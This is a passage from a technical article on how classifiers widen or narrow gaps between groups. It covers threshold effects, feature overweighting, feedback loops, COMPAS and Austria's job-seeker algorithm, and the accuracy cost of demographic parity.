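and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The result is zero when p is 0.5. When p is 0.75 and D is 0.5, it is 0.24, so the classifier predicts the positive outcome for about 99% of people. The inputs are so uninformative that guessing the commoner outcome is nearly always the best bet.

In the running example, D is 1 in each group. The formula gives 0.075 for group A, where most people repay, and −0.075 for group B, where most default. The difference between these values, 0.15, plus the base-rate gap of 0.2 gives the group-aware lender's gap of 0.35. At a threshold of 0.5, the threshold effect therefore amounts to over-predicting each group's more common outcome.

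Leino and colleagues found over-prediction of 2 to 12 percentage points on four public datasets that roughly fit these assumptions. It was largest in the drug consumption dataset, where 78% of people had the more common outcome and D was only 0.86.

### Too much weight on weak evidence

Training can cause over-prediction even when both outcomes are equally common. To show this, Leino and colleagues generated data with one strong feature (an informative input) for each outcome and many weak features that all favoured the positive outcome. The averages for the two outcomes differed by 1 on every feature, but the variance was 1 for the strong features and typically 10 for the weak ones. The correct coefficient is the difference in averages divided by the variance, so it is 1 or −1 for a strong feature and typically 0.1 for a weak one.

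They trained logistic regressions on 100, 500 or 1,000 examples by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the coefficients in small steps using a few examples at a time. The models gave the weak features too much weight and predicted the positive outcome too often. An error in one weak feature hardly matters, but here the errors all push the same way. With 256 weak features, coefficients of 0.11 instead of 0.10 would raise the average log-odds by 256 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 1.28, unless the intercept fell to compensate. (The 0.5 is each weak feature's average over both outcomes.)

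Over-prediction grew with the number of weak features and shrank with more training data. Fitting logistic regression with another optimizer, L-BFGS, also reduced over-prediction and made it occur in fewer of the configurations. This is consistent with the guarantee that the average score equals the base rate on the training data, since that guarantee holds only at the best fit.

Leino and colleagues propose two remedies that remove features from the trained model. "Feature parity" removes the least influential features that point towards the more common outcome, until each outcome has the same number of features. The "experts" method keeps only the features with the strongest influence in each direction. They choose how many to keep by minimizing over-prediction without raising the error on the training data. In a deep network, they apply both methods to the last layer, which is a linear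 model of features that the earlier layers compute.

| Dataset | Commoner outcome | Over-prediction: original, parity, experts | Accuracy: original, parity, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 51.0% | 47.3, 47.2, 10.0 | 52.7%, 52.8%, 90.2% |
| Smokers | 51.9% | 47.4, 45.4, 8.0 | 50.0%, 50.7%, 59.0% |
| Arcene | 56.0% | 2.7, 0.6, 1.2 | 68.9%, 69.0%, 74.2% |
| Colon | 64.5% | 23.1, 22.9, 22.6 | 58.5%, 58.7%, 58.7% |
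| CelebA (deep network) | 50.4% | 7.7, 7.7, 0.2 | 79.6%, 79.6%, 79.9% |
| Synthetic | 50.0% | 24.1, 17.2, 23.6 | 74.9%, 77.9%, 74.8% |

The original prostate model predicted the more common outcome for about 98% of cases, though barely half had it. Keeping only the influential features removed most of this excess and raised accuracy from 53% to 90%, so the over-prediction had not been improving accuracy. But an imbalance in the number of features can't fully explain the over-prediction, because only 44% of the prostate features pointed towards the over-predicted outcome. The experts method also barely helped on the synthetic data, which Leino and colleagues had designed to show the problem. An L1 penalty, which pushes small coefficients to zero, worked best there and cut over-prediction to 5.7 points, but accuracy fell to 71.4%.

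### When over-prediction widens the gap between groups

These experiments measured over-prediction for whole datasets. We can see its effect on two groups by adding errors to the group-aware lender's log-odds in the running example.

| Threshold | Error in the log-odds | Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 67.5% | 32.5% | 0.351 |
| 0.5 | +1 for everyone | 91.0% | 66.8% | 0.242 |
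| 0.9 | None | 6.3% | 0.8% | 0.056 |
| 0.9 | +1 for everyone | 27.0% | 6.5% | 0.206 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 in group A only | 81.5% | 32.5% | 0.490 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 in group B only | 67.5% | 49.5% | 0.180 |

Raising everyone's log-odds by 1 has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.27, or from 0.9 to 0.77. The gap is largest at a threshold of 0.5, so this error narrows the gap for the lender with a threshold of 0.5 and widens it for the lender with a threshold of 0.9.

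Errors that differ between the groups can change the gap more. Suppose the model gives too much weight to dozens of weak signs of reliability. If these signs are more common in group A, the extra weight raises A's scores more than B's and widens the gap. The gap narrows if the signs are more common in group B, in this example to slightly less than the gap in the data. A fully fitted group-aware logistic regression could not inflate one group's average score this way on the training data, because each group's average score must equal its base rate. A group-blind model could, and so could a model whose training stopped early.

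### Measuring amplification in the right direction

Zhao and colleagues (2017) popularized the idea of bias amplification in *Men Also Like Shopping*, a study of models that label images. In one of their datasets, 67% of the cooking images showed women, but a trained model labelled 84% of them as showing women. To measure amplification, they take the group that accounts for most of the actual positives and subtract its share of those positives from its share of the predicted positives.

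Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, use invented counts to show that this measure can be badly wrong. In the first two rows below, each group has 50 members. In the last row, group 1 has 90 and group 2 has 30.

| Classifier | Base rates, groups 1 and 2 | Selection rates | Change in the size of the gap | 2017 measure | Directional measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects all of group 2 | 80% and 20% | 80% and 0% | +0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
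| Selects all of group 1 | 80% and 20% | 100% and 20% | +0.20 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Rejects all of group 1, selects all of group 2 | 33% and 67% | 0% and 100% | +0.67 | −0.60 | 0.33 |

The first two classifiers widen the gap equally, but the 2017 measure is six times as large for the first as for the second. The third widens an existing gap to its maximum, yet the measure is negative. Group 1 has 30 of the 50 positive cases only because it is larger, so the measure wrongly counts the positive outcome as typical of group 1.

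The same thing happened with a real image collection that contains about 2.5 times as many men as women. Men make up 56% of the people pictured with ovens, which is less than their share of the whole collection. The model associated ovens with women even more strongly than the data did, yet the 2017 measure showed bias falling by 0.10.

A third fault is that the 2017 measure uses only predictions, so it can't distinguish a model that wrongly predicts a keyboard when the image shows a man from one that wrongly predicts a man when the image shows a keyboard. Men were 70% of the people pictured with keyboards in the data and 83% in the predictions. Wang and Russakovsky found that the model predicted keyboards too rarely in images of men. The excess of men came from its gender predictions, which were "man" for 78% of the images that contained keyboards.

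Their directional measure separates the two errors. For the effect of group membership on the decision, it takes each group's selection rate minus its base rate, s − p. It reverses the sign for groups in which the positive outcome is rarer than average, and then averages over the groups. With two groups and one decision, this is

[(s_A − p_A) − (s_B − p_B)] / 2

or half the difference between the demographic parity gap and the base-rate gap. A second version measures the opposite effect, where the task influences the predicted group, and applies only to models that predict group membership.

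Wang and Russakovsky also found that the threshold explained most of the amplification in the image collection. The model predicted "man" for 75.6% of images, while the true share was 71.2%. When they changed the threshold to make these shares equal, amplification on the 2017 measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001, so the apparent difference between groups was mostly over-prediction of the more common label. Zhao and colleagues' own correction had reduced amplification only to 0.021.

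Both directional versions compare a model with its data, so a low value does not rule out other disparities, such as the unequal false positive rates of COMPAS. When Wang and Russakovsky trained three kinds of image model five times each, the values also varied too much between runs to tell which kind amplified bias most.

### Too few examples from one group

A model may also learn one group's outcomes poorly because its training data contains few examples of them. *BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies this in the automated scoring of English learners' answers on the California Science Test. Human raters give each short answer 0, 1 or 2 points. English learners write about 14% of the answers, and fewer than 4% of their answers to a typical question earn the top score.

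Training minimizes the average error over all answers, so each group influences the model in proportion to its share of the data. Top-scoring answers by English learners make up less than 1% of all answers. The model therefore learns what a good answer looks like almost entirely from other students, and may treat those students' writing style as a sign of knowledge. Wang and colleagues argue that it will then miss good answers by English learners and score other students' answers too high. Both mistakes widen the gap, because the first lowers the error balance for English learners and the second raises it for other students. The argument is plausible, but a small share of the data does not by itself determine which mistakes a model will make.

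To test it, Wang and colleagues chose five questions with about 200,000 answers each and kept only 1% of the training data, or roughly 1,400 answers per question, about 200 of them by English learners. They trained BERT, an older language model, to predict the scores, and repeated this ten times per question. The model widened the gap in top scores on all five questions by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, a small but statistically significant increase of 3% to 9% over the gap in the human scores.

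They then added 20 top-scoring answers by English learners to the training data, using one of four sources: real answers from the data they had set aside, copies of answers already in the training set, GPT-4o paraphrases of those answers, or synthetic answers. For the synthetic answers, GPT-4o rewrote the scientific content of a good answer by another student in the style of an English learner. A second model discarded results that did not look authentic. The table gives the demographic parity gap minus the base-rate gap, in percentage points.

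| Question | Nothing added | Real answers | Copies | Paraphrases | Synthetic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 1.07 | 0.82 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 1.21 | 1.32 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 1.70 | 2.00 | 2.23 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 1.31 | 1.19 | 1.42 | 0.50 |

The synthetic answers reduced amplification on four questions and changed accuracy by at most about 0.2 points. The reduction was clear on questions 1 and 5, but could have been due to chance on question 3. Nothing reduced amplification on question 4.

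All four methods also raise the English learners' base rate in the training data, which could itself narrow the gap. But copies raise it as much as synthetic answers do, and copies helped much less on questions 1 and 5. The model seems to need new examples of good answers, not just more copies of existing ones.

### Larger gaps in accuracy

A model can be less accurate for one group than another even when both groups have the same number of training examples. Bell and Sagun train a separate model for each group and measure the difference in accuracy, then train one model on both groups and measure the difference again. They divide the second difference by the first to get what they call the amplification factor.

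Bell and Sagun tested this on pairs of image-sorting tasks that stood in for an easy group and a hard group, with the same number of images in each. The factor was 1.19 for ResNet-18, a widely used image model, so joint training made the accuracy gap about a fifth larger. It was 0.84 for LeNet, a much simpler network, perhaps because LeNet did poorly on everything. They attribute the amplification to a tendency to learn simple patterns, which leads a model to fit the easier group better and the harder group worse.

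The same happened when ResNet-18 estimated people's ages from photographs. The model was least accurate for people whom annotators had labelled Black, even though each racial group had the same number of photographs and the same mix of ages. In all but one comparison, the shortfall was larger than expected from separate training. Adding photographs of this group until it had about 1.6 times as many as the others narrowed the accuracy gap.

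Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, derive the errors mathematically for ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients. They add random combinations of the inputs to imitate neural networks of different sizes, and use the same ratio as Bell and Sagun, with squared error in place of accuracy. The result depends mainly on how many parameters the model has for each training example:

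- With more parameters than examples, joint training usually amplifies the difference between the groups. The effect grows as the penalty weakens or training lengthens, and then levels off.
- With fewer parameters than examples, joint training usually shrinks the difference.
- With about as many parameters as examples, joint training first shrinks the difference and then amplifies it as training continues, so stopping at the right time could avoid amplification.

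A heavy penalty or very short training leaves the difference about the same as with separate models.

The ResNet-18 experiments only partly agree with this theory. Bell and Sagun found that amplification peaked early in training and then declined, whereas Subramonian and colleagues predict that it grows with training time in large models. Bell and Sagun also found that a common penalty on large weights had almost no effect on amplification. Making the network wider reduced amplification. This is compatible with the theory when there are more inputs than examples, because amplification then peaks where the number of parameters equals the number of examples. A theory of linear models may miss much of what happens in deep networks, so developers can't use it to decide when to stop training.

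A larger accuracy gap does not necessarily mean a larger gap in selection rates, because selection rates depend on which mistakes a model makes as well as how many.

### Models that learn from their own outputs

Small errors can accumulate when a model's outputs become training data for its successor. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) give the example of photographs of female health workers that don't show whether the woman is a nurse or a doctor. If two-thirds of the women are nurses, the most accurate model labels every photograph "nurse". People post the labelled photographs online, and the next model learns from data with a higher share of women labelled as nurses. A model that instead picks labels at random in the original proportions keeps the share at two-thirds.

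They prove a limit on how far such a process can go. Suppose each round adds m examples with human labels and k with labels from the current model. Suppose also that a model's outputs never differ from its own training data by more than δ on some measure of bias, such as the share of nurses. If e is the model's eventual distance from the original human data, then a fraction k/(m + k) of its training data carries that error, and the model adds at most δ:

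e ≤ e × k/(m + k) + δ, so e ≤ δ × (m + k)/m

If the model produces half of the new labels, the bias can grow to at most twice the initial error, and if it produces 80%, to at most five times. These limits hold for any number of rounds, provided δ does not grow with the dataset.

In an experiment on activities in images, 70% of the human labels were female for activities that the data associated with women. The first model predicted "female" for 90% of these images. After 16 rounds in which 80% of the new labels came from the model, the share was 97%. For activities associated with men, the male share rose in the same way. The limit did not constrain this result, because it allowed a rise of 100 points (five times the initial error of 20 points), and a share that starts at 70% can rise by only 30 points.

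By contrast, when a model sorted pictures, half of them of dogs, into ten classes and supplied 80% of the new labels, its share of dog predictions rose by only 0.8 points over 90 rounds. The model always chose the most likely class, but earlier research had found that classifiers that fit their training data exactly can reproduce its class proportions, much as sampling would.

Language models can also generate text either by sampling or by beam search, which looks for the most likely completion. Taori and Hashimoto retrained GPT-2, an early language model, on its own sentence completions and counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. With a form of sampling, the average number of quotation marks per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. With beam search, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7. The share of toxic completions did not change with sampling but fell from 14.5% to 11.5% with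 beam search, further below the 23% in the human text. Choosing the most likely output can therefore exaggerate a departure from the data in either direction.

Sampling does not always keep a model stable, however. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a small language model on 27,752 professional biographies. Then, for five rounds, they had it write new biographies by sampling and trained it on those. After each round, the model chose between two related professions, such as nurse and physician, for real biographies. The researchers measured the typical difference between men's and women's true positive rates across 28 professions, which differs from a gap in selection rates.

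This difference was 13.2 percentage points after training on the human biographies. It rose to 19.4 points after five rounds of training on continuations the model wrote from real opening lines. By then the model recognized female nurses 43 points more often than male nurses, up from 9 points at the start. In a control that reused the human biographies every round, the typical difference stayed between 11.3 and 13.2 points, so repeated training alone did not cause the increase.

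When the model instead wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples, the difference rose to 18.8 points in the second round and then fell to 13.5. Accuracy also fell, from 80% to 72%, so the difference may have shrunk only because the model was getting worse for everyone. Proskurina and colleagues added no new human-written biographies to the training data in later rounds. That makes m zero in Taori and Hashimoto's formula, which then sets no limit on how far the bias can grow.

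## What have measurements on real data found?

Thresholds, model types and training can each widen or narrow the gap between groups, so theory alone cannot predict how a given model will change the gap in a given dataset. Published studies report both effects. Some results seem to contradict each other only because the researchers compared the decisions with different records.

### Census records and Swiss job seekers

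Höltgen and Oliver compared group-aware and group-blind models on three datasets. Two come from US census survey data that Ding and colleagues prepared, and the third covers job seekers in the German-speaking cantons of Switzerland.

| Data | Positive outcome | Groups (higher base rate first) | People | Base-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US income | Earns over $50,000 | Men, women | 1,664,500 | 0.15 |
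| US income | Earns over $50,000 | White, Black | 1,445,699 | 0.14 |
| US employment | Has a job | Men, women | 3,236,107 | 0.06 |
| US employment | Has a job | White, Black | 2,796,670 | 0.06 |
| Swiss job seekers | Works at least 6 of the next 24 months | Men, women | 69,372 | 0.04 |
| Swiss job seekers | Works at least 6 of the next 24 months | Swiss, foreign | 69,372 | 0.17 |

(A caption in their appendix describes the last column as ratios. A ratio of 0.04 would mean that Swiss women find work a twenty-fifth as often as men, so the figures must be differences, as in the main text.)

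For each pair of groups, they trained a logistic regression and a set of boosted trees, once with group membership as an input and once without. They repeated this on several random splits of the data. The models had between 9 and 28 other inputs, including age, education and marital status.

Leaving the group out of the model's inputs narrowed the demographic parity gap by between 15% and 80%. Accuracy never fell by more than 1% and sometimes rose. The choice of model affected accuracy far more. Among models that used the group, trees were about five percentage points more accurate than logistic regression on the census data. Removing race generally narrowed the gap less than removing sex did. On the census data, removing race narrowed it by around 20%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

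The clearest amplification came from the logistic regression that used sex to predict income. Höltgen and Oliver report that its gap far exceeded the 0.15 in the data, and one of their calculations suggests by how much. They ask what would happen if one deleted the coefficient for sex, −0.86, and left the rest of the model alone. The decision would change for women with scores between 0.30 and 0.5, who are 6.9% of everyone in the data and about 14.5% of women. The gap would therefore fall by 14.5 points. They put this at a 64% reduction, which implies that the aware model's gap was about 0.23, or one and a half times the gap in the data. (A footnote gives the gap as 0.052, but 14.5 points cannot be 64% of that.)

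Retraining the model without sex as an input reduced the gap in its decisions by about 80%. If that gap started at 0.23, it was larger than the income gap in the data before retraining and about a third of it afterward, near 0.05.

In the employment data, however, logistic regression selected women more often than men, even though men's base rate is six points higher. Höltgen and Oliver suggest that women's other characteristics may predict employment more strongly. They also note that dropping sex changed the signed gap more for logistic regression than for the trees, but changed its absolute size less. This suggests that the gap changed sign when they removed sex, in which case the reversal occurred in the model trained without sex. For example, a gap that moves from 0.04 to −0.03 changes by seven points, but its size shrinks by only one.

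The trees produced the largest reduction on the employment data, again about 80%. Results on the Swiss data varied more between random splits, as expected with so many fewer people. The effect on the census data is harder to attribute to a small sample.

### Austria's job-seeker algorithm

All of those models used a threshold of 0.5, where a group coefficient in a logistic regression has its greatest effect on a score. Höltgen and Oliver also examine a system that Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed to decide who should get job training. That system uses a much lower threshold.

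The system sorts job seekers by their predicted chances of finding work. Group A has good chances, group B middling ones and group C poor ones, and only group B has access to the expensive training programmes. People go into group C if their predicted chance of working at least 6 of the next 24 months is below 25%. The service did not disclose its exact sorting procedure, but it published a logistic regression that approximates it. That model has a coefficient of −0.14 for women and a further penalty, applied only to women, for care obligations.

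A coefficient of −0.14 has a small effect at this threshold. It moves a woman into group C only if a man with the same other characteristics would score between 25% and 27.7%. The band is wider for women who look after others, because the care penalty also lowers their scores. By the developers' own figures, 5% of women and 3% of men fall into group C. Defenders of the system replied to critics that it followed people's real chances on the labour market as far as possible. Legal and political disputes led to repeated revisions and delays, and when Höltgen and Oliver wrote in 2025, the service had not put the system into use.

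The researchers had no access to the Austrian records, so they rebuilt the group C decision with the Swiss data and the same 25% threshold. The table gives averages over ten random splits.

| Model | Men in group C | Women in group C | Difference (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with gender | 1.6% | 2.2% | 0.7 | 0.680 |
| Logistic regression without gender | 1.7% | 2.0% | 0.2 | 0.680 |
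| Boosted trees with gender | 3.9% | 8.3% | 4.4 | 0.700 |
| Boosted trees without gender | 4.5% | 6.1% | 1.6 | 0.697 |

AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random person who finds work than to a random person who doesn't. Leaving out gender barely changed the AUROC.

The base-rate gap in these data is four points. The gap from the aware trees is slightly larger, while the gap from the aware logistic regression is less than a fifth of that size. Even the blind trees produce a larger gap than the aware logistic regression. The warning that logistic regression is especially prone to amplification therefore doesn't hold at this threshold, probably in part because logistic regression gives fewer people very low scores. It puts about 2% of job seekers in group C, compared with about 6% for the aware trees, and a decision that affects so few people cannot produce a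 large gap in percentage points. The models differ less in relative terms. Women are 1.4 times as likely as men to be placed in group C by the aware logistic regression, and 2.1 times as likely by the aware trees.

AUROC measures how well a model ranks everyone, so it could miss a change in accuracy close to the 25% threshold. Höltgen and Oliver acknowledge that AUROC has no simple connection to how efficiently a service spends its money. The gap in group C also differs from the gap in access to training, because group A gets no expensive training either. If the model that picks out group A also scored women lower, it would move some women from A into B, making them eligible for that training. The Austrian scheme rests on the further assumption that people with middling chances of finding work gain the most from training, which predictions of employment cannot establish.

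### COMPAS compared with rearrest

Two studies of COMPAS, a score used in the US to predict reoffending, appear to contradict each other. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, conclude that algorithms like COMPAS worsen the racial bias in their data, whereas Wang and Russakovsky found bias amplification close to zero at almost every threshold.

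ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives counts for 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, based on whether the police arrested them again within two years. ProPublica treated a COMPAS score of 5 or more out of 10, which the company labels medium or high risk, as a prediction of rearrest. Here the positive outcome is rearrest, the positive decision is to flag someone as a risk, and group A is Black defendants.

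Of the 3,696 Black defendants, 51.4% had a new arrest and COMPAS flagged 58.8%. Of the 2,454 white defendants, 39.4% had a new arrest and COMPAS flagged 34.8%. At this threshold, the gap in flag rates (the demographic parity gap) is 24 points, twice the 12-point gap in new-arrest rates (the base-rate gap).

COMPAS flagged 46% of all defendants and 45% had a new arrest, so general over-prediction doesn't explain the doubling. It flagged more Black defendants than had a new arrest, and fewer white defendants than did. If both groups had had the same true and false positive rates, whether those of the white or the Black defendants, the gap in flag rates would have been less than four points.

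Wang and Russakovsky used the same COMPAS predictions, and their finding is compatible with this one. For two groups, their measure is half the difference between the demographic parity gap and the base-rate gap. On ProPublica's counts, that is (0.24 − 0.12) / 2, or 0.06. If a court flagged everyone or no one, the demographic parity gap would be zero and the measure would be −0.06. The measure therefore differs by only 0.12 between decisions that remove the gap and decisions that double it. They compared their measure with the difference in false positive rates, which is 0.21 at this threshold, so 0.06 looks negligible in comparison.

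They explain the low values by noting that COMPAS's designers meant it to be calibrated by group, but calibration does not prevent amplification at a particular threshold. They are still right to warn that a low amplification score does not show that a model is fair.

ProPublica's records also contain an error. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) showed that ProPublica applied a two-year cut-off to people without a new arrest but not to people with one, which raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. If the correction lowers the odds of rearrest by the same proportion in both groups and leaves those two rates unchanged, the base-rate gap becomes 11 points and the gap in flags stays at 24 points, still roughly double the base-rate gap.

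### A model that copies COMPAS

For their main result, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai instead compared the disparate-impact ratio in "the original dataset" (0.4821) with the ratio in the predictions of a logistic regression they trained on that dataset (0.3755).

The dataset consists of 60,789 COMPAS scores, and the label appears to be the score itself, divided into a high and a low band. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that this dataset cannot show who reoffended, and they switch to another one when they need that information. The accuracy figures also support this reading, since their model is right about 86% of the time, while they put COMPAS's accuracy at predicting rearrest at about 65%. So does the ratio of white to Black rearrest rates in ProPublica's counts, which is 0.77, far from 0.48. Their result therefore shows that a model trained to imitate COMPAS had a lower ratio than COMPAS, but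 it provides little evidence about whether COMPAS exaggerates a gap in rearrests.

Other details make the figures hard to interpret. High risk means a score of 6 or more in the main text but 5 or more in the appendix. About a third of the scores predict reoffending, and the rest predict violence or failure to appear in court. The text also describes the ratio as the rate of high-risk labels for Black defendants divided by the rate for everyone else, which would be above 1. The ratio is actually the inverse, because a footnote explains that 0.4821 means Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely to get a high-risk label, and 0.3755 means 2.66 times.

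The ratio can fall while the gap in percentage points shrinks. With COMPAS's ratio of 0.4821, the gap is 0.52 times the rate for Black defendants, and with the model's ratio of 0.3755, it is 0.62 times that rate. The gap would therefore have shrunk if the model gave high-risk labels to fewer than 83% as many Black defendants as COMPAS did. This could easily happen, because a logistic regression with a threshold of 0.5 often predicts the rarer label less frequently than it occurs.

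Cofone and Khern-am-nuai summarize the change as a 20.58% increase in disparity. They measure how far each ratio falls short of 1 and calculate the growth in that shortfall:

(0.6245 − 0.5179) / 0.5179 = 0.2058

Later they treat the same figure as the model's share of the bias in the output, attributing 20.58% to the model and 79.42% to the dataset. But the correct denominator for that share is the output's shortfall, which gives 0.1066 / 0.6245, or about 17%, for the model.

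They also report amplification for Hispanic defendants, but the group labelled Hispanic probably includes the Black defendants. It makes up 59% of people in one of their test samples, whereas fewer than 15% of the defendants in a similar ProPublica sample were neither Black nor white.

The appendix has better evidence for their conclusion. There they compare models' predictions with actual rearrests in a corrected version of the ProPublica data. The appendix tables treat "low risk" as the positive prediction, so the people each model flagged are its negative predictions. The table below counts them for the baseline models from two sets of runs and adds COMPAS itself. The comparison group is white defendants in the first row and all non-Black defendants in the others.

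| Who flags the defendants | Rearrested: Black, comparison | Flagged: Black, comparison | Base-rate gap (points) | Gap in flags (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, score of 5 or more | 51.4%, 39.4% | 58.8%, 34.8% | 12.1 | 24.0 |
| Baseline model, first runs | 42.2%, 28.7% | 35.1%, 13.2% | 13.5 | 21.9 |
| Baseline model, second runs | 42.2%, 28.7% | 47.7%, 21.7% | 13.5 | 26.0 |

All three rows show amplification, by a factor of 1.6 to 2. In both groups, the model in the second row flags fewer people than the police rearrested, but the shortfall is proportionally much larger among non-Black defendants. The last two rows are based on only 1,244 people, so their exact values are uncertain.

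In the first set of runs, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also searched for a model that would satisfy demographic parity. The model they chose reduced the gap in flag rates to less than one percentage point by flagging almost nobody, only 14 of 621 Black defendants and 9 of 623 others.

On these data, the racial gap in decisions is larger than the racial gap in recorded rearrests, both for COMPAS with a cut-off of 5 and for the two baseline models. Rearrest is a faulty measure of reoffending, so these figures don't measure how the gap in decisions compares with the gap in actual reoffending.

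### Whose gap counts as the data?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also describe an earlier study by Zou and Khern-am-nuai of US mortgage applications from 2019. In that study, a model trained on lenders' past decisions increased the disadvantage of Black applicants by more than 13%. The records show which applications the lenders approved, so the result compares the model with the lenders it learned from. It does not show how either compares with the rates at which the groups would have repaid.

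Wang and Russakovsky show that the choice of baseline can change even the sign of measured amplification. They gave FitBERT, a tool that uses the language model BERT to fill in missing words, sentences about 32 occupations and had it fill in the pronoun. They then compared the same outputs with three baselines. Amplification was 0.137 against a baseline in which "he" and "she" are equally common in every occupation. It was 0.037 against how often each pronoun occurs with each occupation in Wikipedia, part of BERT's training data. It was −0.125 against US employment statistics, which means the model's associations were weaker than the real differences between occupations.

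### Splitting the COMPAS gap by cause

A total gap also doesn't show how race is associated with the decision. Black and white defendants differ on average in age and number of earlier offences, and both affect the score. ProPublica therefore fitted a regression that adjusted for age, gender, earlier offences, the current charge and later rearrest. It concluded that Black defendants were 45% more likely than comparable white defendants to get a medium or high score.

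Cofone and Khern-am-nuai tried to isolate the effect of race by comparing similar people, using weighting, matching and a "causal forest", which combines many decision trees. They estimate that Black defendants get scores 12% to 19% higher than otherwise similar people. They say they account for criminal history, but the variables they list include marital status and custody status but not the number of earlier arrests, so part of the difference may reflect people's records.

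Plecko and Bareinboim separate three routes from race to an outcome:

- the direct effect, which is what remains when race changes and the other recorded variables stay the same
- the indirect effect, which runs through variables that race may influence, such as earlier offences and the degree of the charge
- the spurious effect, which comes from variables that differ between the groups but that race does not cause, here age and gender

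They apply this to ProPublica's data, with defendants divided into white and non-white, and compare race's effects on rearrest with its effects on COMPAS's predictions. The spurious effects did not differ significantly. The indirect effect, which runs through people's records, was smaller for the predictions than for rearrest. But race had a statistically significant direct effect on the predictions, and not on rearrest.

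COMPAS does not use race as an input, so a "direct" effect of race on its predictions must come through information missing from the analysis, such as other answers on the COMPAS questionnaire. Such an effect shows that the listed variables cannot account for the whole difference in the predictions, but it doesn't identify what accounts for the rest.

Plecko and Bareinboim then measured how much the threshold contributed to the gap, using the margin complement, which is a person's decision minus their score. The threshold contributed along all three routes. A small minority of defendants accounted for most of the direct effect.

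### Opposite effects in intensive care

The same method can reveal differences that partly cancel out in the total. Plecko and Bareinboim used intensive care records from a Boston hospital to predict which patients would die in hospital or stay in intensive care for more than ten days. In their scenario, the half of patients with the highest predicted risk remain in the most acute care unit, so selection benefits the patient and the threshold is the median score instead of 0.5.

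The direct effect of race worked against African-American patients. With the other recorded variables held fixed, they were less likely than white patients to have the predicted outcome, and so less likely to get a place. The indirect effect, which runs through the admission diagnosis and measurements such as blood lactate and a score for organ failure, worked in their favour, as did the spurious effect, which comes from age, sex and chronic illness.

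The threshold widened the difference along each route. Because these differences run in opposite directions, the increases partly cancel out in the overall gap. A hospital that compared only the shares of African-American and white patients in the acute unit could therefore miss much of the threshold's effect. As with COMPAS, a small number of patients had especially large margin complements on the direct route, and Plecko and Bareinboim recommend that the hospital investigate these subgroups.

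The division into routes is valid only if no unrecorded factor confounds the relationships between race, the other variables and the outcome, which cannot be confirmed from the records. For example, if doctors admitted African-American patients to intensive care at a different stage of illness and the recorded measurements did not fully capture this, the difference could appear as a direct effect of race.

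## How much of the gap can be removed, and at what cost?

A lender can always equalize approval rates, for instance by approving everyone, but it gives up accuracy. The loss can be large or almost nothing, depending on how much the lender knows about its applicants, whether it may use group membership, and how much of the gap it wants to close.

### The least error that parity allows

The demographic parity gap cannot differ from the base-rate gap by more than the sum of the two groups' error rates. Turned round, that bound sets a minimum on the errors:

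error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ (p_A − p_B) − (s_A − s_B)

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* proves the inequality for exact parity, where the right-hand side equals the base-rate gap. With base rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 0.2, so at least one group has an error rate of 0.1 or more.

The bound does not determine which group bears the errors. A lender that knows exactly who will repay could equalize approvals by approving 20 defaulters out of every 100 people in group B, refusing 20 repayers out of every 100 in group A, or making ten of each error per 100 people in the respective group. The two groups' error rates add up to 0.2 in all three cases, but the effect on overall accuracy depends on the sizes of the groups. If group B makes up only 5% of applicants, the first option leads to wrong decisions for 1% of all applicants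 and 20% of group B.

For this all-knowing lender the bound gives the exact cost of parity. For weaker models it says little. The group-aware lender in the running example is wrong about 29% of each group before it tries to close any gap, so its error rates already add up to 0.59. But a bound that doesn't bind is no promise that parity will be cheap, as three lenders with equal-sized groups show:

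| What the lender knows | Accuracy with no limit on the gap | Gap | Best accuracy at parity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group only | 60% | 1.00 | 50% | 10 points |
| Group and test result | 70.5% | 0.35 | 68.3% | About 2 points |
| Who will repay | 100% | 0.20 | 90% | 10 points |

In every row, the bound implies an average error rate of at least 10% at parity, and only the last lender reaches that minimum. The first lender approves all of group A and none of group B, so once it must treat the groups alike, it has no other information to base decisions on. The middle lender loses the least accuracy because it can still use the test, and because many of its applicants are about as likely to repay as not.

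### Equal approvals in the running example

The middle lender reaches parity by approving the half of each group with the highest test results. The cutoff is 0.61 for group A and 0.39 for group B, and the lender's decisions are correct for 68.3% of each group.

Compared with the group-aware model, it refuses 175 more people out of every 1,000 in group A, and 99 of those 175 would have repaid. It approves 175 more out of every 1,000 in group B, and 76 of those 175 repay. The total number of loans stays the same.

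Closing this gap opens up others. Among approved applicants, 78% in group A and 58% in group B now repay, compared with 73% and 66% under the group-aware model. Repayers in group A are now less likely to get a loan than repayers in group B (65% against 73%).

### The most accurate rule under a limit on the gap

A lender might accept a small gap instead of insisting on none. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, derive the most accurate classifier for any limit on the gap. It uses correct group-aware scores and moves the threshold in opposite directions for the two groups:

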